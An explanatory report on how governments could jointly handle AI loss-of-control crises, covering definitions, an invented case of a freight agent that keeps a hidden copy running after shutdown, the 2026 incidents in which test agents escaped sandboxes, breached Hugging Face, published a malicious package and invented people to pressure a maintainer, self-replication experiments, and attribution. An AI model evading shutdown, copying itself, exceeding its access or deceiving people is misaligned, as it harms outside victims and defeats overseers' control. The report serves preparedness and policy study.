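# How countries can respond together to an AI crisis, and hold one another and AI companies to account

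## What is an AI loss-of-control crisis, and who would have to respond?

An AI loss-of-control crisis is an emergency in which an AI system keeps acting after the people responsible for it can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it, and governments must act before anyone has established the facts. Most AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, fall far short of this. A company notices the fault, fixes it and perhaps informs a regulator. A crisis is more severe or moves faster. It is also likely to involve several countries, because AI systems run on rented computers that may be anywhere, and each company or government controls only some of them.

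Some governments have started to plan for such emergencies. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities mean something worse than the usual damage from faulty software. The plausibility of the danger is still disputed. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of relevant behaviours, such as deception and self-copying, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The newest models in those studies date from mid-2025, so the grade is of little use for judging later ones.

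### An invented case

Suppose a company in Canada, the developer, trains an AI model. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. A freight company in the Netherlands, the deployer, pays for access to the model and builds an AI agent around it, a system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent's standing task is to keep the booking system running at the lowest cost, and for this it has passwords, a company credit card and permission to rent more computers. It rents them from a cloud provider, a business that lets customers use the machines in its data centres over the internet. The provider has its head office in the United States and its machines in Ireland and Singapore.

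One Friday, the freight company's engineers switch the agent off to replace it. On Monday, bookings are still changing because a copy of the agent is running in a second cloud account. The agent had opened the account and started the copy some weeks earlier, since a system with a backup agent breaks down less often. Nobody had told it to do this or forbidden it.

How bad this is depends on what the agent copied. If it copied only its instructions and surrounding software, the copy must still send every request to the model on the developer's servers in Canada, and the developer can stop it by refusing those requests. If it also copied the model weights, the copy can run without those servers, so refusing requests won't stop it. An agent could obtain the weights by breaking into the machines that store them, or by downloading them if a developer has published them.

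The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, lists self-copying among the capabilities that would make an AI system hard to contain. In one laboratory study it cites, researchers presented files to a model as its own weights, and the model copied them to new servers. The report also notes that models could not reliably get past practical obstacles such as a cloud provider's identity checks. That finding comes from tests in 2025 or earlier and may not hold for newer agents.

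### Three ways to define loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a July 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, applies the term to situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The freight agent plainly meets the oversight condition. Whether its consequences qualify is a matter of judgement, because the definition contains no measure of "potentially catastrophic". The study found the same gap in AI companies' published safety frameworks, which set no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

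Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tried to supply a scale in November 2025. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then sorted events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), which gave them three degrees:

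- Deviation is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, as with human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses. They adjusted for inflation a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached that amount. Of the 12 scenarios, eight fell into the bounded category, four into the strict one, and none below the line. Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control.

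The degrees are useful as vocabulary, but the numbers behind them are weakly supported, and Stix and colleagues say the boundaries are not exact. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so the literature gives no particular support for a threshold of $1.4 billion rather than $5 billion or $20 billion. Stix and colleagues also used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence because they had nothing better. The scale therefore has no good place for an agent that does little damage but that nobody can remove, which is roughly the freight company's situation. The threshold is also American, and losses of several billion dollars spread across 20 countries might not count as a national emergency in any of them.

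*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) is a framework that classifies scenarios by the response they allow instead of the damage they do. It covers only scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Where it is impossible, no response plan can help, and the only remedy is to build more robust systems beforehand. The framework divides the costly cases into adversarial and accidental loss of control. In adversarial cases, an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control. In accidental cases, control is lost because of the structure of the situation. For example, many agents interact faster than people can supervise them, or a society depends on AI systems so heavily that it can no longer switch them off.

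The division matters in practice because the two kinds of crisis need different responses. An adversary adapts to whatever responders do, so they have to keep their measures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. An accidental spiral stops once somebody breaks the connections that feed it, and normal service can resume fairly soon. Gruetzemacher concedes that the two overlap in complex cases. The freight agent, for example, made a spare copy because copies improve reliability, which looks accidental, but the copy defeated a shutdown. An engineer who finds the second account has no quick way to tell which kind of problem it is.

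### Where the definitions disagree

Definitions of loss of control differ most on whether control must be hard to regain. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides developers on complying with the EU's AI Act, refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, without specifying whether they can regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires in its main text that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Its glossary instead requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the same wording.

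In 2025, a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database although its instructions forbade any changes. This was loss of control on a literal reading of the EU code, because the users could not reliably direct the agent, but not under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because they regained control without difficulty. Stix and colleagues classify the incident as a deviation. They argue that the drafters of the EU code cannot have meant to include such events, since the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant impact on the European market. That reading is reasonable, though the code's wording does not require it.

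Definitions also differ on whose control matters. Uuk and colleagues say control is lost when the developer can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that the system operate outside *anyone's* control, which is a much stronger condition once a third party has obtained the weights. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that the literature often leaves "control" undefined. It adds that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it.

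Definitions also differ on whether loss of control can be gradual. Gruetzemacher includes gradual dependence on AI among the accidental cases, and the *Singapore Consensus* also covers control that people cede passively. Uuk and colleagues leave passive loss out. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader, and includes any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. That would include the freight agent from the moment it opened the second account.

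For emergency planning, it is more workable to start from the wider definition of loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Responders cannot apply a definition based on recovery on the first day, because they do not yet know whether control will be extremely costly to regain. Under the wider definition, whether a loss of control amounts to a crisis is a separate judgement about severity and speed. The wider definition also produces more false alarms. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the work by Stix and colleagues, warns that grouping minor failures with serious ones invites overreaction to the minor ones and poor preparation for the serious ones.

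### Misuse, state attack and ordinary failure

In misuse, a person directs an AI system to cause harm and the system does roughly what that person wants. If a criminal gang used the freight agent to steal from customers, the police would have someone to arrest, and someone could call the agent off. A deliberate attack by a state is similar, except that the person giving the orders works for a government. The victim's government then has to deal with the attacking state as well as the software, and may consider sanctions or retaliation. In a loss of control, there may be nobody who can call the agent off, even under strong pressure.

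An ordinary software failure is not a loss of control. A faulty booking program that charges customers twice stops when someone switches it off and does not rent another computer to keep running, whereas switching off the freight agent did not work. The cause of a failure is a poor guide to whether it counts as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues expect that plain malfunctions could set off a loss of control, just as misalignment (a system pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended) could.

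Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose that a thief steals the weights from the Canadian developer, strips out the safeguards and sets up an agent with instructions to extort money and keep itself running. A week later the agent has moved to new machines and changed its passwords, and the thief cannot stop it either. The developer lost control when the weights were stolen, but on the "anyone's control" test, control was lost a week later. The *Singapore Consensus* allows for loss of control through a deliberate human decision to release a highly agentic system, whereas Uuk and colleagues include only loss that no human intended. The victims receive the same demands from the same software before and after the thief loses control. They cannot see whether a thief, a foreign intelligence service or nobody is in charge, and their governments may have to choose a response before they find out.

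### Who holds which lever

No single actor in the freight case can stop every possible copy of the agent. The table shows what each actor could do and the limits of its control.

| Actor | What it can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Canada) | Stop the model on its own servers, refuse the agent's requests, search its records for what the agent did | Copies of the weights on other people's machines |
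| Deployer (Netherlands) | Cancel the passwords, credit card and permissions it gave the agent | Accounts that the agent opened elsewhere |
| Cloud provider (United States, with machines in Ireland and Singapore) | Suspend the customer's account, switch off the rented machines, preserve evidence | Other providers' data centres and private computers |
| Network operators | Block traffic to and from known addresses | The machines themselves, which keep running, and traffic from addresses nobody has identified |
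| Governments | Compel companies under their jurisdiction where the law allows it, warn other governments and ask for their help | Companies and machines under another state's authority |

The rows also run roughly from least to most disruptive. A developer that shuts down one model inconveniences its customers, while a government that orders a network shutdown may cut off hospitals. Gruetzemacher expects an abrupt step between the two. An incident that one company cannot stop within a single data centre probably involves many copies or many cooperating agents, so closing just two or three data centres is unlikely to be enough. Measures against data centres and networks also work only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can control, and an agent that has spread to consumer devices may not.

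The ability to intervene is of little use to an actor that does not know it should. In the freight case, the cloud provider sees a customer who pays on time, and only the deployer knows that the customer should not exist. More generally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cloud providers, model developers and hosting platforms can each assess and manage different risks, but they share little information with one another.

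The legal power to compel is also less certain than the table may suggest. In Britain the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has proposed emergency powers that would let the government obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during a crisis. The law firm Burges Salmon, in its summary of the proposal, describes these powers as recommendations for a future AI bill. In the United States, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that the federal government's AI Action Plan left open questions about who has the authority to do what.

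Even with clear powers at home, the Dutch government could not order a data centre in Singapore to switch off a machine. It would have to persuade the American provider or the government of Singapore, and explain what it knew and how it knew it. Coordinating a response therefore means getting warnings and requests in time to whoever can act on them, even if that is a rival government with reasons to doubt them. Assigning responsibility is a separate task. The developer trained the model, the deployer gave it a credit card, the provider rented out the machines without asking many questions, and several states allowed this on their territory. Any of them might owe something to the people whose freight never arrived.

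## Why would an uncontrolled AI agent not stop at a border?

Borders do little to contain an AI agent because it does nearly all its work by sending requests over the internet, which reach a computer abroad much as they reach one next door. But reports of "escaped" agents often conflate two situations that call for different responses.

In remote action, the model stays on the servers its developer uses while the agent acts on computers elsewhere, for example by logging in to an account, uploading a file or writing to a stranger. An escaped copy, as in the worse version of the freight case, runs from weights on machines the developer doesn't control, so the developer can't switch it off.

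*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in (gaining access to someone else's system) and breaking out (leaving a closed test environment) from full escape. Sourbut writes that the first two have happened, while full escape remains hypothetical. An agent can break out of one company's test environment and into another company's system without its model moving.

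### Acting abroad from servers at home

Many AI agents act online, so their effects can easily cross borders, according to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*. Anything connected to the internet is in principle exposed to intruders. Sourbut's examples include his own laptop and the Australian government's Medicare system.

Several features of ordinary computing make distance unimportant. A password works from anywhere, so an agent that finds one on a public web page can use it against a company on another continent. Programmers in most countries also download software from the same few public registries, and a flaw in a popular program is present wherever the program runs. An agent can also work through rented machines and free web services, so the victim sees traffic from the company that owns them, which may be in a third country.

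Some checks do slow an agent down. Many services ask a new customer for a phone number or a payment card. Security software may detect odd behaviour, and a person may refuse a request that looks wrong. Thousands of companies and volunteers run these checks, and they apply them to domestic and foreign traffic alike.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest known case began inside OpenAI, during a test of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. On 8 July 2026, agents in the test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They also improvised a message board inside an internal OpenAI service that supplied them with software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later examined the records with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)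 estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, that it held more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The data missed a small part of the activity, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material about their test. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of the platform's production server workers. In under 13 hours, they expanded their access from one worker to administrator level across several groups of machines. They also took credentials, private code and some evaluation data. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four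 accounts on four other services during the same incident, one as a relay and another for storage.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of the runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

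In one of the three cases, an agent reached victims it never chose. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure.

Meta and Google have also acknowledged incidents, but in much less detail. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had breached another company during a security test and changed that company's internal systems. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular that left the model connected to the internet. Google also traced its case to a misconfigured test environment.

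In a different kind of incident, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately switched on internet access. They had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one security challenge. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. That implies unsanctioned behaviour in nine of the 43 Mythos runs, about one in five, and in one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

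In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but notes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant. The one-in-five rate is not a reliable guide to ordinary use, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and an error in the instructions sometimes led agents to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution.

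How many borders did these agents cross? The published accounts answer this only in part.

| Case | Who ran the agents | Who was affected | What is known about location |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | OpenAI (United States) | Hugging Face (headquarters in New York) and accounts on other services | OpenAI mentions Hugging Face machines in four regions and does not name them |
| Anthropic, from April | Anthropic (United States), with Irregular | Three organisations; 15 systems ran the package | Anthropic names neither the organisations nor their countries |
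| Meta, confirmed in August | Meta (United States), with Irregular | One company | Meta has not named the company |
| Google | Google (United States) | Real computer systems outside the test | Few details are public |
| AISI, July | AISI (United Kingdom), using American models | Users of GitHub, an American platform for sharing code | AISI does not give the users' countries |

Only the AISI case is clearly international on the public record. A British body ran models from two American developers, and the agents acted on an American platform whose users could have been anywhere. The other cases may have been international too. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) places Anthropic in San Francisco, but the test machines could have been elsewhere. These gaps in the record make it harder for a government to establish whether its own companies were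 among the victims.

The number of victims also grew after the first reports. The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents* said that the damage was limited to code repositories and corporate accounts, and that Britain, the EU and the United States were each following events on their own timetables. Tom's Guide reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their sites.

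### What it takes to move the model

None of these incidents required anyone to move a model. Moving one means transferring a large file and then finding somewhere to run it, and the second step is much harder.

Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. A fast data-centre line carries 10 gigabits per second, so it could transfer them in a little over 13 minutes, whether the other end is in the next town or overseas. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes more than nine days, and its security team has that long to notice.

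To run at a useful speed, a model of this size has to be held in the fast memory of specialised chips. If each chip has 80 gigabytes, the weights alone fill 13 of them. A server usually has eight such chips, so the copy needs at least two servers, which leaves some memory for the work. Newer chips hold more, and engineers can compress the weights with some loss of quality. Running hundreds of agents at once would still take at least a rack of scarce hardware. Few organisations own that much, and they would probably notice if someone else were using it.

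Cloud providers rent out such machines in many countries, so the weights would not have to stay in any one of them. But renting takes money and an account, and ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that the July agents had neither. They earned nothing and bought no computing, and somebody else paid for every machine they used. ITWeb contrasts them with what researchers in Singapore and Berkeley call a self-sovereign agent, which earns revenue, controls its own funds, buys its own computing and copies itself to persist.

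ITWeb argues that closing the remaining gap takes no new research, since a business can already buy each of those abilities for its agents. That is persuasive for an agent whose owner gives it money, like the freight company's agent with its credit card, but less so for an agent that starts with nothing. Anthropic reports that during the PyPI incident, Claude needed a phone number to open an account and tried several ways to get the money for one. All of them failed, but Claude later found an email provider that let it continue without paying.

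These obstacles are weaker for a smaller model. A model with 26 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), each stored in half a byte, is a 13-gigabyte file. It can be sent over the 10-gigabit line in about ten seconds and fits on a good home computer, but it is far less capable than the models behind the July incidents. If its developer has published the weights, nobody has to steal them, because copies are already on computers in many countries.

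### Can models copy themselves?

AISI studied this by breaking self-replication into component skills and testing seven leading models on each. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating a cloud provider's ordering system. They struggled to copy themselves onto the machines they obtained and to keep access to them. AISI concluded that the models could not yet perform every component, and cautioned that a model that could might still fail to carry out the whole sequence. The work dates from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models it tested.

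In May 2026 the research group Palisade published a test of the whole sequence, in which agents had to break into a machine, install a working model there and start it. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert who said that within 12 months the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

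Those percentages come from favourable conditions, and the unsigned website Live in the Future lists several. The target machines already had suitable chips and ran software with flaws that a competent administrator would have fixed. The agents had explicit instructions to replicate, and no human reviewed their commands. Palisade, an outside group, also had no access to the weights of Claude or GPT, so its experiment cannot have shown those models copying their own weights to another machine. The experiment does show rapid improvement in getting a working model onto somebody else's machine, the skill that AISI had found weak.

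On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published its own experiments involving cheap connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, which tend to be poorly secured. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (Gupta, 2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps needed to spread, but struggled to complete the whole sequence. It also reports that GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model with published weights, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security steps.

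*The AI That Refuses to Die*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, gives more detail, though the source calls for some caution. GLM-5.2 spread through all eight simulated devices on a test network in four of five trials, and through seven in the fifth, but it installed a smaller model on them rather than copying itself. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one).

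At that speed, a reply of 500 tokens takes more than 20 minutes, and a full day yields about 34,000 tokens. An agent this slow could not come close to the July agents' pace. It would still be a nuisance, because its hardware would sit in people's living rooms and no single company could switch it off. Anthropic expects small models to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. This date is an extrapolation, and simplified tests are weak evidence for it. Anthropic also expects such systems to spread slowly.

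These experiments all measure ability, and there is little evidence on whether a model would try to spread without instructions. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The agent took computing power and used it for something that earns money, but the account does not describe it copying itself. Anthropic states that in the cases it reviewed, Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape.

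### Why not just switch it off?

A sceptic can fairly reply that the agents in every known incident of 2026 acted remotely. The models ran where their developers or testers had put them, and whoever was in charge could end the runs. The public record supports this, since OpenAI's account does not list model weights among the things its agents took, and AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. The sceptic would conclude that an agent acting across borders is a security problem for one company, and that governments have little to coordinate.

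This reply holds only if somebody knows there is something to switch off. AISI's hour began with an alert on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of trouble, but the earliest intrusion was in April. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had noticed nothing.

OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI did not link the attack to its models until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and announced it publicly. OpenAI therefore did not end the attack by switching its agents off. METR found that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons its investigators could not determine.

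Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed some earlier signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced unusual network activity to the same security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In late May, an internal team had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

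Shutting the agents down also took several steps. OpenAI began stopping the test runs shortly after the alert of 19 July. It reported that the model family behind most of the attack had been shut down by 23 July. It halted all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had overlooked. In the first hours of 20 July alone, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

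When a developer switches off an agent, any material the agent left on another company's computers remains, and later agents can use it. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found access material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator rights. In the AISI tests, later agents picked up accounts and files that an earlier one had left on GitHub, and GitHub had to help clean up.

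The record may also underrepresent escaped copies. These incidents came to light largely because companies and testers had logs of their agents' actions and some of them searched those logs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation found its own cases around the same time as AISI. An escaped copy would leave no such logs with the developer. The lack of known escaped copies is still some evidence that they are rare or nonexistent, but it is weaker evidence than a search of 141,006 transcripts.

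Even when an agent acts remotely, one company may not be able to stop it alone. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that the AI lab Irregular observed agents changing the model they ran on without being told to. With this ability, the freight agent could switch to another company's model if the developer in Canada refused its requests. Each company could cut the agent off in turn, but only if that company had heard about the agent and recognised it.

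The sceptic's reply does not work at all for capable models with published weights. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. If somebody ran GLM-5.2 on a server in Brazil and lost control of it, the Chinese company that trained the model could do no more to stop it than the Brazilian police, and probably less, because the police might be able to find the server.

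## What happens when nobody knows who caused the attack?

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an attack, and on whose behalf. It is often slow even when all the suspects are human. An AI agent might also carry out an attack that nobody ordered, which would call for a different response.

Hugging Face faced this problem in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an entire intrusion into the company's systems. Hugging Face had gone to the police, but did not know which model powered the agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. Both companies are American. In *More on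 the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has studied how American officials might handle such uncertainty after a much worse attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND conducted over two months beginning in spring 2025. The exercise is part of a series about crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task.

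Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and an expert briefed the group on events. The players then discussed the courses of action their fictional staffs had prepared and recommended what to do next. RAND analysts later reviewed the notes to find the judgements that the players' decisions had depended on.

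The four groups had 50 players. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. RAND had invited officials from the departments responsible for defence, foreign affairs, finance and commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, while the fourth had only officials.

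In turn 1, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on machines controlled by software, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and similar attacks were reported worldwide. Nobody knew who was behind it. The players had to advise the president on whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

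Turn 2 was set a week later. The players received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems around the world and begun taking control of factories. Their motives were unknown, and they did not communicate with anyone. The players had to review their earlier advice and decide what to do next.

### Responses that exclude one another

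All four groups discussed who was the most likely culprit, and in particular whether China was involved. Their preferred response depended heavily on the answer:

- If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. Smith and colleagues describe this as a rapid mobilisation and do not specify whether it would include a first strike.
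- If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation. Governments often talk to a state while preparing to fight it, but to cooperate against an agent, each side would have to tell the other which of its own networks the agent had entered. Neither is likely to do that while the other is moving forces towards it.

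A wrong guess would be harmful either way. If the United States mistook a rogue agent for a Chinese attack, it would lose the help of the government best placed to act against copies of the agent on Chinese machines, and it might start a war. If it mistook a Chinese attack for a rogue agent, it might give China a list of American weak points.

The players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards stronger responses and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. This is worrying because an agent that keeps spreading would make more attacks look likely. The players wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, but if a government moves forces to deter a rival, the rival may think it has already been blamed for the attack.

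### Measures that fit either case

The players also looked for "no-regret" actions, which a government could take regardless of who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems. They also suggested isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. They doubted that the government could shut down such machines on a large scale.

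These measures are not entirely "no-regret". Isolating a data centre cuts off its customers. A rival may also notice that the United States is securing its military communications and mistake this for preparation for war. A message explaining the reason would help if there were a channel for sending it and the rival had reason to believe it.

All four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue agent but difficult to arrange in time. They wanted diplomatic plans that would work whether the attacker was an adversary or a rogue agent. They also wanted a back channel with China, set up beforehand so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so leaders would need a separate, trusted way to communicate. The players also expected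 to coordinate with partner governments, but none of the proposed plans is specifically about allies.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a paper on international AI governance, also recommends diplomatic back channels and networks that connect experts directly. It says leaders need to plan how they will explain an AI crisis to the public, partly to avoid blaming the wrong party.

The players wanted the government to be able to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and to tell an accident from an intentional attack. But investigators might trace an agent to a Chinese company without learning whether the company had lost control of it, a customer had misused it or the Chinese government had given the orders. If the developer has published the model's weights, identifying the model tells investigators even less. For example, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate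 the July attack, and an attacker in any country could have used the same model.

The players noted that most people with the skills to do this work are at private companies. The government would also depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the agents were doing.

None of the seven proposed capabilities or five "playbooks" (prepared plans) covers how to hold a developer or a government accountable for the harm. The players wanted to identify an agent's owner mainly to choose a response and, if necessary, to rally other countries against a dangerous attacker. That is of limited help if the owner is a company that made a mistake.

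### How much the exercise can show

The exercise is better evidence about how American officials and analysts reason than about how a real crisis would go. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the runs cannot show whether Beijing would have answered a call, or what it would have believed. The script also settled who was responsible after a week, which may not happen in a real crisis. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs, and four runs are too few to show how the mix of players affected the results.

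The exercise's design also partly explains the finding that attribution mattered so much. The scenario withheld the culprit's identity and then asked the players whom they suspected, so naturally they wanted to know. Their reasons for calling the responses incompatible are more informative, because those reasons would also apply outside the exercise.

The RAND centre responsible for these four runs has conducted hundreds of simulations, according to its web page, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. But these cover many different scenarios, and their number doesn't make the result of any one of them more certain. In the centre's newsletter, Girven describes the goal of the exercises as preparedness rather than prediction.

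*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so the exercises did not test what happens when the culprit might be either a rival state or nobody. But two related problems arose. The officials had no trustworthy way to check the developer's account of its model's risks, and they debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted governments or more widely, including with potential adversaries.

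### How much is a denial worth?

A country can ask a rival whether it was responsible, but a denial would be weak evidence of innocence because a guilty government would probably deny it too. The answer is useful only to the extent that guilty and innocent governments would answer differently.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival ordered an attack, and the rival denies it when asked. Suppose also that guilty states issue such denials 80% of the time, while innocent states do so 95% of the time and otherwise stay silent or refuse to discuss the matter. In 100 such cases, the rival would be guilty in 60 and innocent in 40. The guilty states would issue 48 denials (80% of 60) and the innocent ones 38 (95% of 40). About 56% of the denials (48 of 86) would therefore come from guilty states, so the denial should lower the government's estimate by only about four percentage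 points.

Now suppose that the government asks for logs showing what the agents did and what instructions they had. A guilty state would have to forge logs to show that it had not ordered the attack, and could do so convincingly only 5% of the time. An innocent state could supply real ones 70% of the time. In the same 100 situations, three guilty states and 28 innocent ones would send convincing logs. Three of those 31 states are guilty, so the probability that a state is guilty falls to about 10% if it sends such logs.

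| Rival's reply | How often a guilty state gives it | How often an innocent state gives it | Suspicion afterwards, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 80% | 95% | 56% |
| Convincing logs | 5% | 70% | 10% |
| No convincing logs, although asked | 95% | 30% | 83% |

These percentages are invented, and nobody has good data to estimate the real ones. The method, Bayes' rule, still shows what the result depends on.

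Asking for evidence can make an innocent state look more suspicious, as the last row shows. In this example, an innocent state fails to supply the logs 30% of the time, perhaps because it has none or because they contain military or commercial secrets. When that happens, suspicion of it rises from 60% to 83%. Rival governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what they would share and making sure that their companies keep the necessary records.

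The logs also have to be checkable. If guilty states could forge them 35% of the time instead of 5%, the same logs would leave suspicion at about 43%. A government that was already 90% sure of the rival's guilt would still be about 39% sure after receiving logs with the 5% forgery rate, so evidence may have less effect once leaders have made up their minds.

A denial can also be sincere but wrong. OpenAI did not connect the July attack with its own agents until 20 July, so it could have honestly denied responsibility if asked on 17 July. A government is in a worse position than the developer because it would first have to find out which of its companies to ask.

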